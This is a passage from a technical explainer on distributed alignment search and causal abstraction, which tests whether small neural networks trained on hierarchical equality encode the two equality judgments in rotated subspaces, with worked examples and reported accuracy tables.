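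A variable can also be spread over several parts of a system that has no weights. One circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* has an inner node for the left equality and another for the final answer, but none for the right equality. The right equality is true exactly when the two inner nodes agree. Geiger and colleagues show that we can therefore relabel the circuit's states, without losing information, to get the ordinary circuit that compares two equalities. To change the left equality while keeping the right one fixed, we have to change both nodes.

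In this example, the original circuit's output only copies the second node, so it isn't obvious that the circuit really compares two equalities, even though the relabelled version does. The relabelling also uses a logical comparison rather than a rotation. If we allow any relabelling, we risk finding the hypothesis in systems that don't implement it.

### Is the choice of neurons as axes arbitrary?

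When discussing the 20-degree network, Geiger and colleagues call the choice of basis (the set of axes used to describe the activations) "arbitrary". They are right about that network. The hidden activations enter only a weighted sum, so we could replace H₁ and H₂ with any rotated pair, such as Y₁ and Y₂, adjust the output weights to match, and get exactly the same O for every input. We therefore couldn't determine from the network's behavior which pair was the "real" neurons.

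The argument doesn't carry over directly to the hierarchical equality network, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, if we apply ReLU to the activations (1, −1), we get (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation takes to about (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the neurons can therefore change the network's behavior. We can still reorder them or multiply each by a positive number, since these operations give the same result before or after ReLU. So ReLU makes the neurons special axes, up to reordering and positive scaling.

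Researchers call this a privileged basis, and some evidence suggests that networks use it to encode information. Sutter and colleagues recount that Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information, and that later work found unusually large activations concentrated in particular neurons. They describe most of this evidence as indirect and note that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which fits poorly with the idea that each concept has its own neurons.

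A theoretical result in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds to the case for neurons. The paper compares networks that solve the same tasks. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if each coordinate of one corresponds to a coordinate of the other, perhaps after rescaling. Weak alignment normally reveals little about individual neurons, but the paper shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and the task is hard enough, they are also strongly aligned. This would be surprising if neurons were arbitrary axes. It isn't clear that hierarchical equality is hard enough for the result to apply.

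*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) analyses a family of optimisation problems using the similarities between a network's responses to different inputs. It shows that the best pattern of similarities determines what each neuron responds to, provided that the neurons' responses are "different enough", even though rotating the activations leaves the similarities unchanged. The paper presents this result as a partial justification for studying single neurons in the brain.

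I would put less weight on either result than their conclusions might suggest, because neurons can be special without each belonging to one high-level variable. In the hand-built network, for example, the neuron ReLU(p − q) computes a definite quantity that depends on both pairs, and no rotated axis would describe that neuron better. The failure of the localist searches is evidence against separate sets of neurons for the two equalities, but it leaves open whether individual neurons mean something in finer-grained terms.

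If ReLU doesn't mix neurons, the mixing in the trained network has to come from its weights. Each first-layer neuron receives 16 numbers, eight from each pair. To depend only on the left pair, it would need weights of zero, or nearly zero, on the right pair's eight numbers. Training doesn't favor separate neurons for separate pairs, so the weights are unlikely to divide this cleanly.

This kind of mixing can be harder to undo than the 20-degree rotation. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u + v), where u comes from the left pair and v from the right. If v is −0.7, the neuron outputs zero whether u is 0.5 or 0.1, and no rotation of the layer can recover the difference from this neuron. Other neurons may still carry the information needed for the swap. But while the weights of the network without ReLU guaranteed that a suitable rotation existed, the weights here do not, so one has to look for a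 rotation in the trained network and test whether it works.

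## Learning a rotation that separates the two judgments

A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 independent angles, too many to try every combination. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced along with their experiment, adjusts all the angles together by gradient descent, the same process of small corrections that trains a network. The network's own weights stay fixed.

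### The algorithm

The rotation is an orthogonal matrix R, a square table of numbers whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying a layer's n activations by R gives n new coordinates, each a weighted sum of neurons. The researcher chooses a layer and a number k, then assigns the first k coordinates to the left equality and the next k to the right. Starting from an arbitrary R, the program repeats these steps:

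1. Take a base, a source and the counterfactual label from the high-level model.
2. Run the network on both inputs as far as the chosen layer.
3. Multiply both sets of activations by R.
4. Overwrite the base's k coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to neurons.
6. Run the remaining layers and read off the probabilities of "true" and "false".
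7. Measure the error against the label and adjust R to reduce it.

Each adjustment actually averages over a large batch of cases. The rotated swap itself is short: Wu, in *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, writes steps 3 to 5 in five lines of code. As a formula, it is

h* = R⁻¹ (P₀ R h_b + Σⱼ Pⱼ R h_sⱼ)

Here h_b is the layer's activations on the base, h_sⱼ is its activations on the source for variable j, and h* is what the later layers receive. Pⱼ keeps the coordinates assigned to variable j and sets the rest to zero. P₀ keeps the coordinates that the swap does not replace. The sum has two terms for a double swap and one for a single swap, in which case P₀ also keeps the coordinates of the other equality.

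For a single source, the formula simplifies. If u₁ to u_k are the rows of R that belong to the variable,

h* = h_b + Σᵢ (uᵢ · h_s − uᵢ · h_b) uᵢ

We measure how far the source and base differ along each direction, then move the base by that amount. In *What is DAS doing?*, sfeucht describes the same operation using projections. The result keeps the base's activations outside a subspace and takes the source's inside it, so rotating the k directions within that subspace doesn't change the result. When k is 8, DAS finds an eight-dimensional subspace for each equality, and the individual coordinates within it need not mean anything on their own.

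The training objective is to minimise

L(R) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | bᵢ, sᵢ; R)

where m is the number of cases, yᵢ is the counterfactual label for base bᵢ and source sᵢ, and p is the probability that the network gives that label after the rotated swap. (For double swaps, sᵢ stands for both sources.) This is the cross-entropy. A case adds 0.11 to the sum if the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. IIA would be no use as an objective, because a tiny turn of R usually changes no answers and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

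Minimising cross-entropy doesn't always maximise IIA, though. Suppose we want to find the direction that carries the first input in the 20-degree network from the previous section. We turn the network's output O into a probability by applying softmax to O and a fixed score of zero for "false". At 20 degrees, the correct angle, all 16 swaps succeed and the average cross-entropy is 0.384. At 10 degrees, one swap fails, but the average cross-entropy is slightly lower, at 0.377. Gradient descent starting from the unrotated neurons would settle near 10 degrees and miss the angle that gives perfect IIA.

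This happens because the toy network's outputs are so uncertain. If we multiply O by ten, the best angle moves to about 16 degrees, where every swap succeeds. Networks trained on hierarchical equality are much more confident. The one in Geiger's tutorial ended with an average cross-entropy of 0.014 on ordinary examples, equivalent to a probability of about 98.6% for the right answer. The mismatch is therefore probably small in those networks. But any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gives the toy network a perfect score, so even an IIA of 100% doesn't determine the exact direction.

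### Why the matrix has to be orthogonal

The general definition of a rotated swap allows any invertible function in place of R, but Geiger and colleagues restrict R to orthogonal matrices so that the method, as they put it, concentrates on rotation rather than scaling. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged), so step 5 takes little computation and loses no information.

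Requiring the matrix to be orthogonal keeps the new axes perpendicular, so we read a variable from the source along the same direction in which we change the base. With a general matrix, we could read along one direction and write along another. For a single coordinate in a layer of 16 neurons, this doubles the number of free parameters from 15 to 30, which gives the search more ways to succeed by accident. Orthogonality also rules out scaling the axes, but scaling alone wouldn't affect the swap. If we doubled a coordinate for both base and source, then halved it on the way back, the result would be the same.

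The restriction to rotations can also hide a variable. Suppose two neurons hold H₁ = x₁ + x₂ and H₂ = x₂. To read x₁, we compute H₁ − H₂, but to change x₁ alone, we change only H₁. No rotation does both exactly, but a general matrix can. This example shows that orthogonality is an assumption of the method, although Laird (2024) says in *Distributed Alignment Search* that independent variables must have orthogonal subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) drops this assumption and allows the learned matrix to be any invertible matrix.

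After an ordinary gradient step, the rows of R would no longer be perpendicular. The library PyTorch avoids this by storing a different matrix, A, and computing R from it in a way that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One option is the matrix exponential, R = exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal). In two dimensions, A is determined by a single number θ, and exp(A) is the rotation by the angle θ, so gradient descent can change θ freely. With 16 neurons, A is determined by the 120 numbers mentioned above.

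### One direction in the hand-built network

In the hand-built network, we can write down a suitable direction without any search:

u = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)/2

Dividing by two gives u length one. In the earlier example, the base has a matching left pair, and the source's first four neurons hold 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4. The base's coordinate along u is 0 and the source's is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4, so we add 0.4u to the base. This puts 0.2 in each of the first four neurons. They sum to 0.8, as in the source, so the network treats the left pair as different. The base's right pair is also different, so the answer becomes "true", as the high-level model requires.

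The reverse swap exchanges the roles of the two inputs. The base's coordinate is now 0.4 and the source's is 0, so we subtract 0.2 from each of the four neurons. Two of them go negative, and the sum of all four falls to zero.

| Left pair goes from | Neurons 1–4 before | Neurons 1–4 after | p | q | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same to different | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.9999987 | true |
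| Different to same | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |

Both swaps start from an answer of "false" and end with the correct answer. (On other inputs, a computer's rounding errors could leave a sum that isn't quite zero, and this network's margins are small enough for that to matter.)

Copying a single direction can always turn "different" into "same", which copying a single neuron could never do. This works because each neuron in the second layer weights neurons 1–4 equally and neurons 5–8 equally, so it receives only the two sums p and q. Since p is twice the coordinate along u, replacing that coordinate replaces p and leaves q unchanged. A second direction, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1)/2, does the same for the right equality. The other six dimensions have no effect on the output.

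Neither pattern in the "after" column could come from a real input, because the first has neurons 1 and 3 both positive and the second has negative numbers. A rotated swap can therefore put the network in a state it never normally reaches. Here that does no harm because only the sums matter.

Elsewhere it might. Laird describes an objection by Makelov and colleagues, who use a network with three hidden neurons holding (x, 0, x). The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x′ as the source's value. The hidden activations become

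((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The swap works perfectly, yet it never touches the neuron that the network uses. It reads the source's value from a neuron with no influence on the output and writes it through one that is otherwise always zero. Copying either neuron on its own would have no effect, so this danger arises only because we allow rotated directions.

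Makelov and colleagues call such a result an illusion. According to Laird, the developers of DAS reply that the criterion behind this objection would also rule out directions that a network really uses. They may be right about the criterion, but the example still shows that a successful swap can bypass the normal computation.

### Settings and running time

For each of their three high-level models, Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 labeled cases for training and 19,200 for testing. Each case could include two sources. They used batches of 6,400, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 10 passes through the data, so each search adjusted R 100 times per pass and at most 1,000 times in total. They ran each search three times with different random seeds on the same frozen network and kept the best result.

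The experiments used k = 1, 2 or 8 for layers of 16 neurons and k = 2, 4 or 16 for layers of 32. At the largest k for each layer size, the two equalities together take up the whole layer, so swapping both replaces all of the base's activations there.

One DAS search of one layer took 502 seconds, compared with 31 for the window search, but DAS's running time doesn't depend on how many alignments are possible. The main results cover 54 combinations of high-level model, layer, width and k, with three DAS runs for each. If each of the 162 runs took 502 seconds, together they would take almost 23 hours.

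### What can go wrong

A search for a rotation in the third layer is certain to fail. Rotated swaps there have the same 75% limit as swaps of whole neurons, because for any R the formula for h* also splits into one part from the base and one from the source. The limit holds for every k, however long the search runs.

Even in a suitable layer, gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, where every small turn of R increases the error but a distant R would give a lower one. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point matters, so they kept the best of three runs. A high score shows that at least one rotation passes the test, but a low score may mean only that the search got stuck.

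*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched for the carry digit in a language model's addition, comparing three seeds for the selected location. On held-out problems, the best swap produced the required number only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The 50% floor doesn't apply here because the answers are numbers. Scores were about as poor on the problems used for tuning, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. The model might not represent the carry in the assumed form, or the search might have missed it.

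Gradient descent can't adjust k, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over different values. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a single dimension because its variables have only two values. Equality also has two values, and one direction was enough in the hand-built network, but that isn't true of every two-valued variable.

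Suppose the second layer received two separate sums, neurons 1 + 3 and neurons 2 + 4, and treated the left pair as different if either was nonzero. Take a base with 0.8, 0, 0, 0 in the first four neurons and a source with a matching left pair. A swap along u gives 0.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2. The total is zero, but the two sums are 0.4 and −0.4, so the network still treats the pair as different. We would need to swap two directions to change the judgment, even though it is still a yes or no.

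A k larger than necessary doesn't lower the score if the extra directions have no effect on the output. In the hand-built network, any k from 1 to 4 can give a perfect score for both equalities. The best k is therefore not a reliable measure of how many directions the network uses for a judgment. In one run that Chang and colleagues describe in detail, the best k was 10 for the left equality and 4 for the right, although the task treats the two pairs alike.

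A variant called Boundless DAS learns k along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate an adjustable degree of replacement, so gradient descent can move the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates. Learning k doesn't guarantee success, since the failed search for the carry digit used this variant.

A more basic limitation is that a variable may lie on a curved set, which no rotation can straighten. Suppose two neurons store the left equality as a distance from the origin (1 for same, 2 for different) and the right equality as an angle (0 degrees for same, 90 for different). To change only the left equality from same to different, we have to move from (1, 0) to (2, 0) if the right pair matches, but from (0, 1) to (0, 2) if it doesn't. A swap that handles both cases has to copy both neurons completely, which also copies the right equality. Switching to polar coordinates could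 solve this, but that is a non-linear change.

Geiger and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks for such cases, but doubt they will often be needed, because the connections between a network's layers are linear. Sutter and colleagues have since tried non-linear maps on hierarchical equality.

Lastly, R has n² entries, which is only 256 for 16 neurons but about 262,000 for 512. Geiger and colleagues estimate that rotating all the word representations in one layer of BERT-base, a fairly small language model, would take 15.4 billion entries. The shorter formula for h* uses only the k directions that belong to the variable, so two directions among 512 neurons need only 1,024 numbers. *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), which apply DAS to language models, learn just these directions, and Stanford NLP's *Trainable Interventions* has a version that learns only one.

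### Matching effects instead of learning a rotation

Chang and colleagues designed PLOT to avoid training a separate rotation for every layer and every k. It searches for neurons that, when swapped, change the network's output in the way that swapping a high-level variable changes the correct answer.

For hierarchical equality, the method uses 1,000 pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the program swaps one neuron and records the change in the probabilities of "false" and "true". If the probabilities go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7), it records (−0.6, 0.6). Doing this for every pair gives the neuron an "effect signature" of 2,000 numbers. Each equality gets a signature in the same way from the high-level model, where a change from "false" to "true" counts as (−1, 1) and no change as (0, 0).

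The program then matches the two equalities to all 48 hidden neurons at once by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Write aᵢ for the signature of equality i, cⱼ for the signature of neuron j, and Tᵢⱼ for the amount moved between them. The program looks for the T that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − cⱼ‖²

plus a term that spreads the amounts more evenly. Each equality sends out half the material, and each neuron receives 1/48 of it. Moving material between similar signatures costs little, so a large Tᵢⱼ suggests that neuron j helps to carry equality i.

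To build a swap, the program keeps the K neurons with the largest amounts for an equality and rescales those amounts into weights that add up to one. It then moves each of these neurons from its base value toward its source value by its weight times a strength λ. A separate set of 1,000 pairs determines K, λ and the size of the spreading term, and no step uses gradient descent.

Over ten seeds, PLOT took an average of 3.94 seconds and DAS took 184.31, so PLOT was about 47 times faster. Both ran on the same kind of laptop processor. The times include fitting, choosing the settings and the final test, but not training the network. PLOT's average accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.993 against 0.997 for DAS.

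PLOT was faster mostly because DAS had to search over layers and values of k. Chang and colleagues trained a rotation for every combination of two equalities, three layers and 16 values of k, which makes 96 rotations at about 1.9 seconds each. Someone who already knew the right layer and k would need only two rotations, which would take about as long as PLOT. The 184 seconds can't be compared directly with the 502 seconds reported for a single search by Geiger and colleagues, who used 640 times as many training pairs and different hardware.

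PLOT's accuracy is perhaps more surprising than its speed, because it works with whole neurons, which did badly in the earlier searches. It may do better partly because it has more freedom. It can combine neurons from different layers, and it can use the same neurons for both equalities, since the tests swap only one equality at a time. It can also push a neuron past its source value to make up for neurons it leaves out. In the hand-built network, for example, if the base holds 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 and the source's left pair matches, moving neuron 1 by twice the difference takes it to −0.4 and makes the sum zero. Changing one neuron is enough for this input, though not for most others.

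But in the one run whose settings Chang and colleagues list, PLOT used six neurons at strength 6 for the left equality and five at strength 5 for the right. On average, each neuron moved by exactly the difference between its base and source values, so these swaps may have been close to ordinary copying. Chang and colleagues trained their own networks on a fixed set of 100 objects, and the original network may not have had neurons that worked as well. Still, the result makes it more likely that the earlier neuron searches failed partly because they chose the wrong neurons.

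On larger networks, PLOT can also choose where to run DAS. In a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, running DAS on every layer took about 510 minutes and reached an average accuracy of 0.896. Using PLOT to pick the layers beforehand cut the time to 25 minutes, with an accuracy of 0.875.

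## The reported accuracies by layer and subspace size

Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on every layer of their networks, with three subspace sizes for each layer width. The table gives the IIA for the two hypotheses about equality, where k is the number of directions for each judgment.

| Neurons per layer | k | Both equalities, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Left equality only, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
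|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A useless swap scores about 0.50, so rotated swaps work well in the first layer, a little in the second, and hardly at all in the third. In the first layer, the best windows of adjacent neurons reached only 0.60 for both equalities.

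### Training data, best of three runs

Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the cases DAS trained on. Training scores can be too high, because a flexible search may fit accidents of the data. Such overfitting is probably minor here, because a swap depends only on the subspaces that the rotation picks out, and specifying an eight-dimensional subspace of a 16-dimensional layer takes 64 numbers. DAS had 640,000 cases, or 10,000 per number. Geiger and colleagues plot accuracy on unseen cases in an appendix but don't tabulate it. Chang and colleagues fitted their rotations to only 1,000 pairs and still averaged 0.997 on held-out pairs.

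Reporting only the best run hides how often the search succeeds. All three runs also used the same frozen network, so the table can't show how much the results would vary between networks trained from different random initial weights.

The study describes its best result as 100%, but any accuracy of at least 99.5% rounds to 1.00. At 99.5%, 3,200 of the 640,000 training cases would fail, and a constructive abstraction allows no failures.

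### What the small subspaces add

The three values of k are a sixteenth, an eighth and a half of the layer in both networks. The scores for both equalities in layer 1 are 0.88, 0.97 and 1.00 in the narrower network, and 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 in the wider one. The scores are highest when k is half the layer, but these scores give the least information about where the judgments are.

Suppose the first layer only copies the 16 input numbers, adding a constant so that ReLU doesn't change them. Eight neurons hold w and x, and the other eight hold y and z. If we assign the first eight to the left equality and the rest to the right, swapping in the first eight neurons' values from another input replaces the whole left pair. The later layers then receive what an ordinary input would have produced, and they classify it correctly. IIA would be 1.00 at k = 8, even though this layer doesn't compare w with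 x or y with z.

Four directions would also be enough. Each object in the narrower network has four numbers, and a rotation can pick out the four differences between w and x. Copying those from the source makes the base's left pair match if the source's does. With fewer than four directions, part of the base's difference survives, so a swap can't turn a mismatched pair into a matching one. A quarter of single swaps ask for exactly that, which limits the copying layer to 0.75 on single swaps. (In the wider network, each object has eight numbers, because the layers are four times as wide as an object. The copying layer would then need eight directions.)

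The four scores at small k, from 0.88 to 0.97, are all well above 0.75. They support the claim that nearly everything the later layers use about a pair fits into a few directions, which the scores at half the layer can't show. They would also suggest that the first layer has already condensed each pair into something much smaller than the pair itself, if the later layers check every difference. But the later layers might check only one or two, since random vectors seldom come close to each other in even a single number. One or two directions would then be enough for the copying layer as well.

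The double swaps are also a weaker test when each subspace takes up half the layer, because the new state then keeps nothing from the base. Half of it comes from the first source and half from the second. A single swap of the left equality produces the same kind of state, with the base in place of the second source, so the double swaps test nothing that the single swaps don't. At k = 2 in the narrower network, 12 of the 16 dimensions keep the base's values during a double swap. The overall accuracy of 0.97 means that whatever those 12 dimensions hold about the base's own two pairs rarely interferes with the answer.

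The rise in accuracy from 0.88 to 0.97 as k goes from one to two suggests that a second direction carries part of the judgment. One direction per judgment was enough in the hand-built network, but in a trained network each of the 16 second-layer neurons can weight the first layer differently. However, a search that got stuck at k = 1 would also produce this rise.

### The left equality should not score lower

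In the first layer, the left-equality model scores lower than the both-equalities model in five rows of the table and ties with it in the sixth. It should score at least as high in every row, because any alignment for both judgments contains one for the left alone.

The discrepancy is clearest at k = 8 in the narrower network, where the scores are 1.00 and 0.90. Here every swap, for either hypothesis, builds a state from the left half of one input, a, and the right half of another, b:

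| Swap | Left half from (a) | Right half from (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Left equality only | source | base |
| Right equality only | base | source |
| Both equalities | first source | second source |

In every case, the correct answer is "true" if the left equality of a agrees with the right equality of b. The left-only cases are therefore the same kind of test as the others, and a rotation that passes at least 99.5% of one set should pass nearly as many of the other. Its score would drop to 0.90 only if its failures were about 20 times as common in the left-only data.

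The scores at k = 2 in the narrower network, 0.97 and 0.85, are also hard to reconcile. If a quarter of the both-equalities cases were single swaps of the left equality, and every failure fell among them, the rotation would still get 88% of those swaps right, compared with 85% for the dedicated search.

Gradient descent most likely stopped at a poor rotation in all three left-only runs. This inference assumes that both columns describe the same network, as the study's account implies. Applying the both-equalities rotation to the left-only cases would settle the question. The results of Chang and colleagues also support this explanation. They trained a separate rotation for each judgment, with up to 1,000 passes through a small dataset, and scored above 0.99 for the left equality alone.

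Geiger and colleagues note that their best alignments are with the both-equalities model, but that model's lead over the left-equality model probably reflects the quality of the search. If the right equality gets all the remaining directions, a perfect left-only alignment yields a perfect alignment for both. The two hypotheses can be distinguished only when some directions belong to neither judgment, so the evidence for a separate right-hand judgment comes mainly from the small subspaces.

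### Why accuracy falls after the first layer

Some of the layer pattern follows from the architecture. The output scores are only weighted sums of the third layer's activations, so the network must have combined the judgments by that layer. It can combine them earlier because it has three hidden layers and two are enough for the task, one to compare the objects in each pair and one to combine the results.

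The measured scores in the third layer are between 0.49 and 0.53, so the 75% limit derived earlier can't fully explain them. Let D again be the score for "true" minus the score for "false", and suppose D is M whenever the network answers "true" and −M whenever it answers "false". A swap replaces one part of D, which we call g, with the source's value. We assume g depends only on the left equality. There are eight combinations, since the base can be any of the four kinds of input and the source's left pair can match or not.

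| How much g changes with the left equality | Correct combinations | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| By less than M | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| By more than M | 6 of 8 | 75% |

For example, suppose both pairs in the base match, so that D equals M. If the source's left pair doesn't match, the swap should change the answer to "false", which requires moving D by more than M. Reaching 75% would therefore require the third layer to retain a strong trace of the left equality alone, which is unnecessary because the layer only has to produce D. The measured scores are consistent with a layer that has already merged the two judgments, though DAS may also have missed a trace.

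Scores of 0.49, slightly worse than a constant answer would earn, are possible because DAS minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors.

Another ReLU layer follows the second layer, so the 75% limit doesn't apply there in general. The low second-layer scores, 0.51 to 0.57 in the narrower network and 0.63 to 0.67 in the wider one, are therefore specific to these networks. They suggest that the networks do most of the combining in the second layer. If the third layer does little more than pass the result along, D depends almost linearly on the second layer, and the 75% limit applies there too.

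The wider network may keep the judgments partly separate for longer because it has more room to represent them. But this comparison of two widths rests on very few trained networks, and another pair might reverse the order.

DAS may again have missed good rotations in these layers. For the left equality in the third layer, the window search scored 0.57, while DAS scored 0.50 at every subspace size. Copying whole neurons is a special case of a rotated swap, so DAS could in principle have matched the windows of the same size. Either DAS missed an alignment that the cruder window search found, or the window scores, which were already doubtful, are wrong. Neither possibility affects the first layer, where the high scores show that good rotations exist.

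### Rounding the rotation to whole neurons

A learned rotation might owe its success to a few neurons that happen to dominate it. To check, Geiger and colleagues converted their best rotations into alignments with whole neurons. Each row of the rotation matrix is one of the new directions, and each column is a neuron. Their program works as follows:

1. Ignore the signs and find the largest entry in the matrix.
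2. Assign the neuron in that column to the direction in that row.
3. Set the whole row and the whole column to zero, so that neither can be chosen again.
4. Repeat until every direction has its own neuron.

The program then restores the signs, which make no difference to a swap. The neurons assigned to the first k directions now stand for the left equality, and those assigned to the next k stand for the right. No further training takes place. The resulting scores are:

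| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Left equality only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the first layer, rounding lowers the score for both equalities from 1.00 to 0.73. If every swap that should preserve the answer did so, a score of 0.73 would mean that fewer than half of the swaps that should change the answer worked. The successful rotation evidently relies on combinations of neurons that rounding destroys.

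Even so, 0.73 is well above the 0.60 from the window search. The rounded alignment can use neurons from anywhere in the layer, and it starts from a rotation that already separates the judgments, which helps identify the neurons that matter to each one. The window search has neither advantage. But rounding does better in only this one of the six comparisons. The two methods tie at 0.56 for both equalities in the second layer, and the window search does better in the rest. When the rotation barely separates the judgments, it provides little information about which neurons to choose.

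The 0.60 for the left equality is harder to explain, since the best left-only rotation scored 0.99. The study rounds the best rotation "from each category". If a category is a column of the results table, the two figures come from different networks, the 0.73 from the one with 16 neurons per layer and the 0.60 from the one with 32.

The study calls 0.73 the score of the best localist alignment, but another choice of whole neurons might score higher. The score comes from only one of the 12,870 ways to split the layer's 16 neurons into two sets of eight. The rounding rule is also flawed, because two rotations that perform identically can round to alignments with different scores. Rotating the left equality's eight directions within the subspace they span changes no answers, but it does change the matrix entries, so the program may choose different neurons.

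A better rule would add up the squares of a neuron's entries over all the directions of the left equality. This total measures how much of the neuron lies in the left subspace, and it stays the same however we rotate the directions within that subspace. When the two subspaces fill the layer, each neuron's totals for the left and right equalities add up to one. We could then give the left equality the eight neurons with the highest left totals. This might not beat 0.73, but the result wouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of directions.

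Geiger and colleagues also measured the angles of their learned rotations and report that most basis vectors turn, from which they conclude that the representations are highly distributed. The rounding experiment is better evidence for this than the angles are. In the hand-built network, neurons 1–4 carry the left equality. A rotation that mixes only those four neurons could turn each axis by a large angle, but the subspace would still consist of the same four neurons, so rounding would recover them and score 1.00.

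### Later experiments with rotations

Geiger and colleagues mention a replication in pyvene, a software library for interventions on neural networks, but give no separate scores for it. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own networks and code. They used held-out cases and ten random seeds, and they report both the maximum, which shows whether the search ever found a good rotation, and the mean, which indicates how reliably it finds one.

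They describe their results for rotations as consistent with the original pattern, but report that accuracy for both hypotheses about equality "decreases substantially in the third layer". In the original table, most of the fall has already happened by the second. The spare layer could explain this difference, because a network can solve the task perfectly whether it combines the judgments in its second layer or its third. Only the low score in the third layer should appear in every network of this shape.

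Sutter and colleagues found no fall when they replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear map, so the fall may reflect the limits of rotations more than what a layer contains. They also tracked the scores during training, using subspaces of eight directions in the first layer. The accuracy of the rotations rose gradually as the network learned the task. This is reassuring but not very informative, since even the copying layer would show the same rise, because its IIA at this subspace size equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

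Chang and colleagues report the most detailed scores. They test cases where the source changes the judgment (sensitivity) separately from cases where it doesn't (invariance). The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds for DAS and for PLOT, which works with whole neurons.

| Test | DAS | PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Left equality, sensitivity | 0.9938 ± 0.0041 | 0.9923 ± 0.0155 |
| Left equality, invariance | 0.9998 ± 0.0004 | 0.9988 ± 0.0026 |
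| Right equality, sensitivity | 0.9934 ± 0.0047 | 0.9913 ± 0.0190 |
| Right equality, invariance | 0.9999 ± 0.0003 | 0.9901 ± 0.0209 |
| Average | 0.9967 ± 0.0016 | 0.9931 ± 0.0127 |

With DAS, more than 99% of the swaps that should change the answer do change it, so the high average does not conceal a swap that does very little. Almost all of the few remaining errors are failures to change the answer. Swaps fail on six or seven of every 1,000 sensitivity pairs, where the answer should change, and on one or two of every 10,000 invariance pairs, where it should stay the same.

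PLOT's average varies about eight times as much from seed to seed as DAS's. Its weakest result is for invariance on the right equality, where DAS is nearly perfect. This fits how the methods work, since DAS can use a direction that doesn't affect the other pair, while PLOT has to change whole neurons.

These experiments are less demanding than the original in some respects. Each swap replaces only one judgment, and each judgment has its own rotation, so the two subspaces may overlap. The scores are therefore more comparable to the left-only column of the original table than to the column for both equalities. The held-out pairs are also new combinations of the same 100 objects, whereas the original study drew new random vectors.

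The subspaces may also be large. Chang and colleagues list the settings of only one run, which used ten first-layer directions for the left equality and four for the right. Objects have four numbers in this experiment as well, so a first layer that only copied its input could also succeed with subspaces of these sizes. The original scores at k = 1 and k = 2 remain better evidence of how compactly the network stores each judgment.

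In that same run, PLOT did slightly better than DAS, averaging 0.9955 against 0.9930. Its overall score might also improve with different settings. When Chang and colleagues kept PLOT's spreading term small, the average sensitivity stayed near 0.996, compared with 0.992 in the main experiment and 0.994 for DAS.

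## Whether the network stores sameness or the identities of the objects

As in the example of the copying layer, a subspace can pass every test of the left equality while holding only copies of w and x, which the later layers then compare. Geiger and colleagues ran two more searches to check whether their trained networks work this way, one across the whole layer and one inside the left-equality subspace.

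### Searching the layer for the first object

The search across the whole layer used the identity model, in which a swap replaces the base's first object with the source's, w′. The correct answer is therefore the truth value of

(w′ = x) = (y = z)

where x, y and z come from the base. In the copying layer, this swap would work perfectly if k were large enough. We would copy the neurons that hold w, and the later layers would receive exactly what the input (w′, x, y, z) produces. In the trained networks, it hardly worked at all. The last two columns of the table give the results of the search inside the left-equality subspace.

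| Neurons per layer | k | Identity, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Directions in nested search | Nested identity, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.50 |
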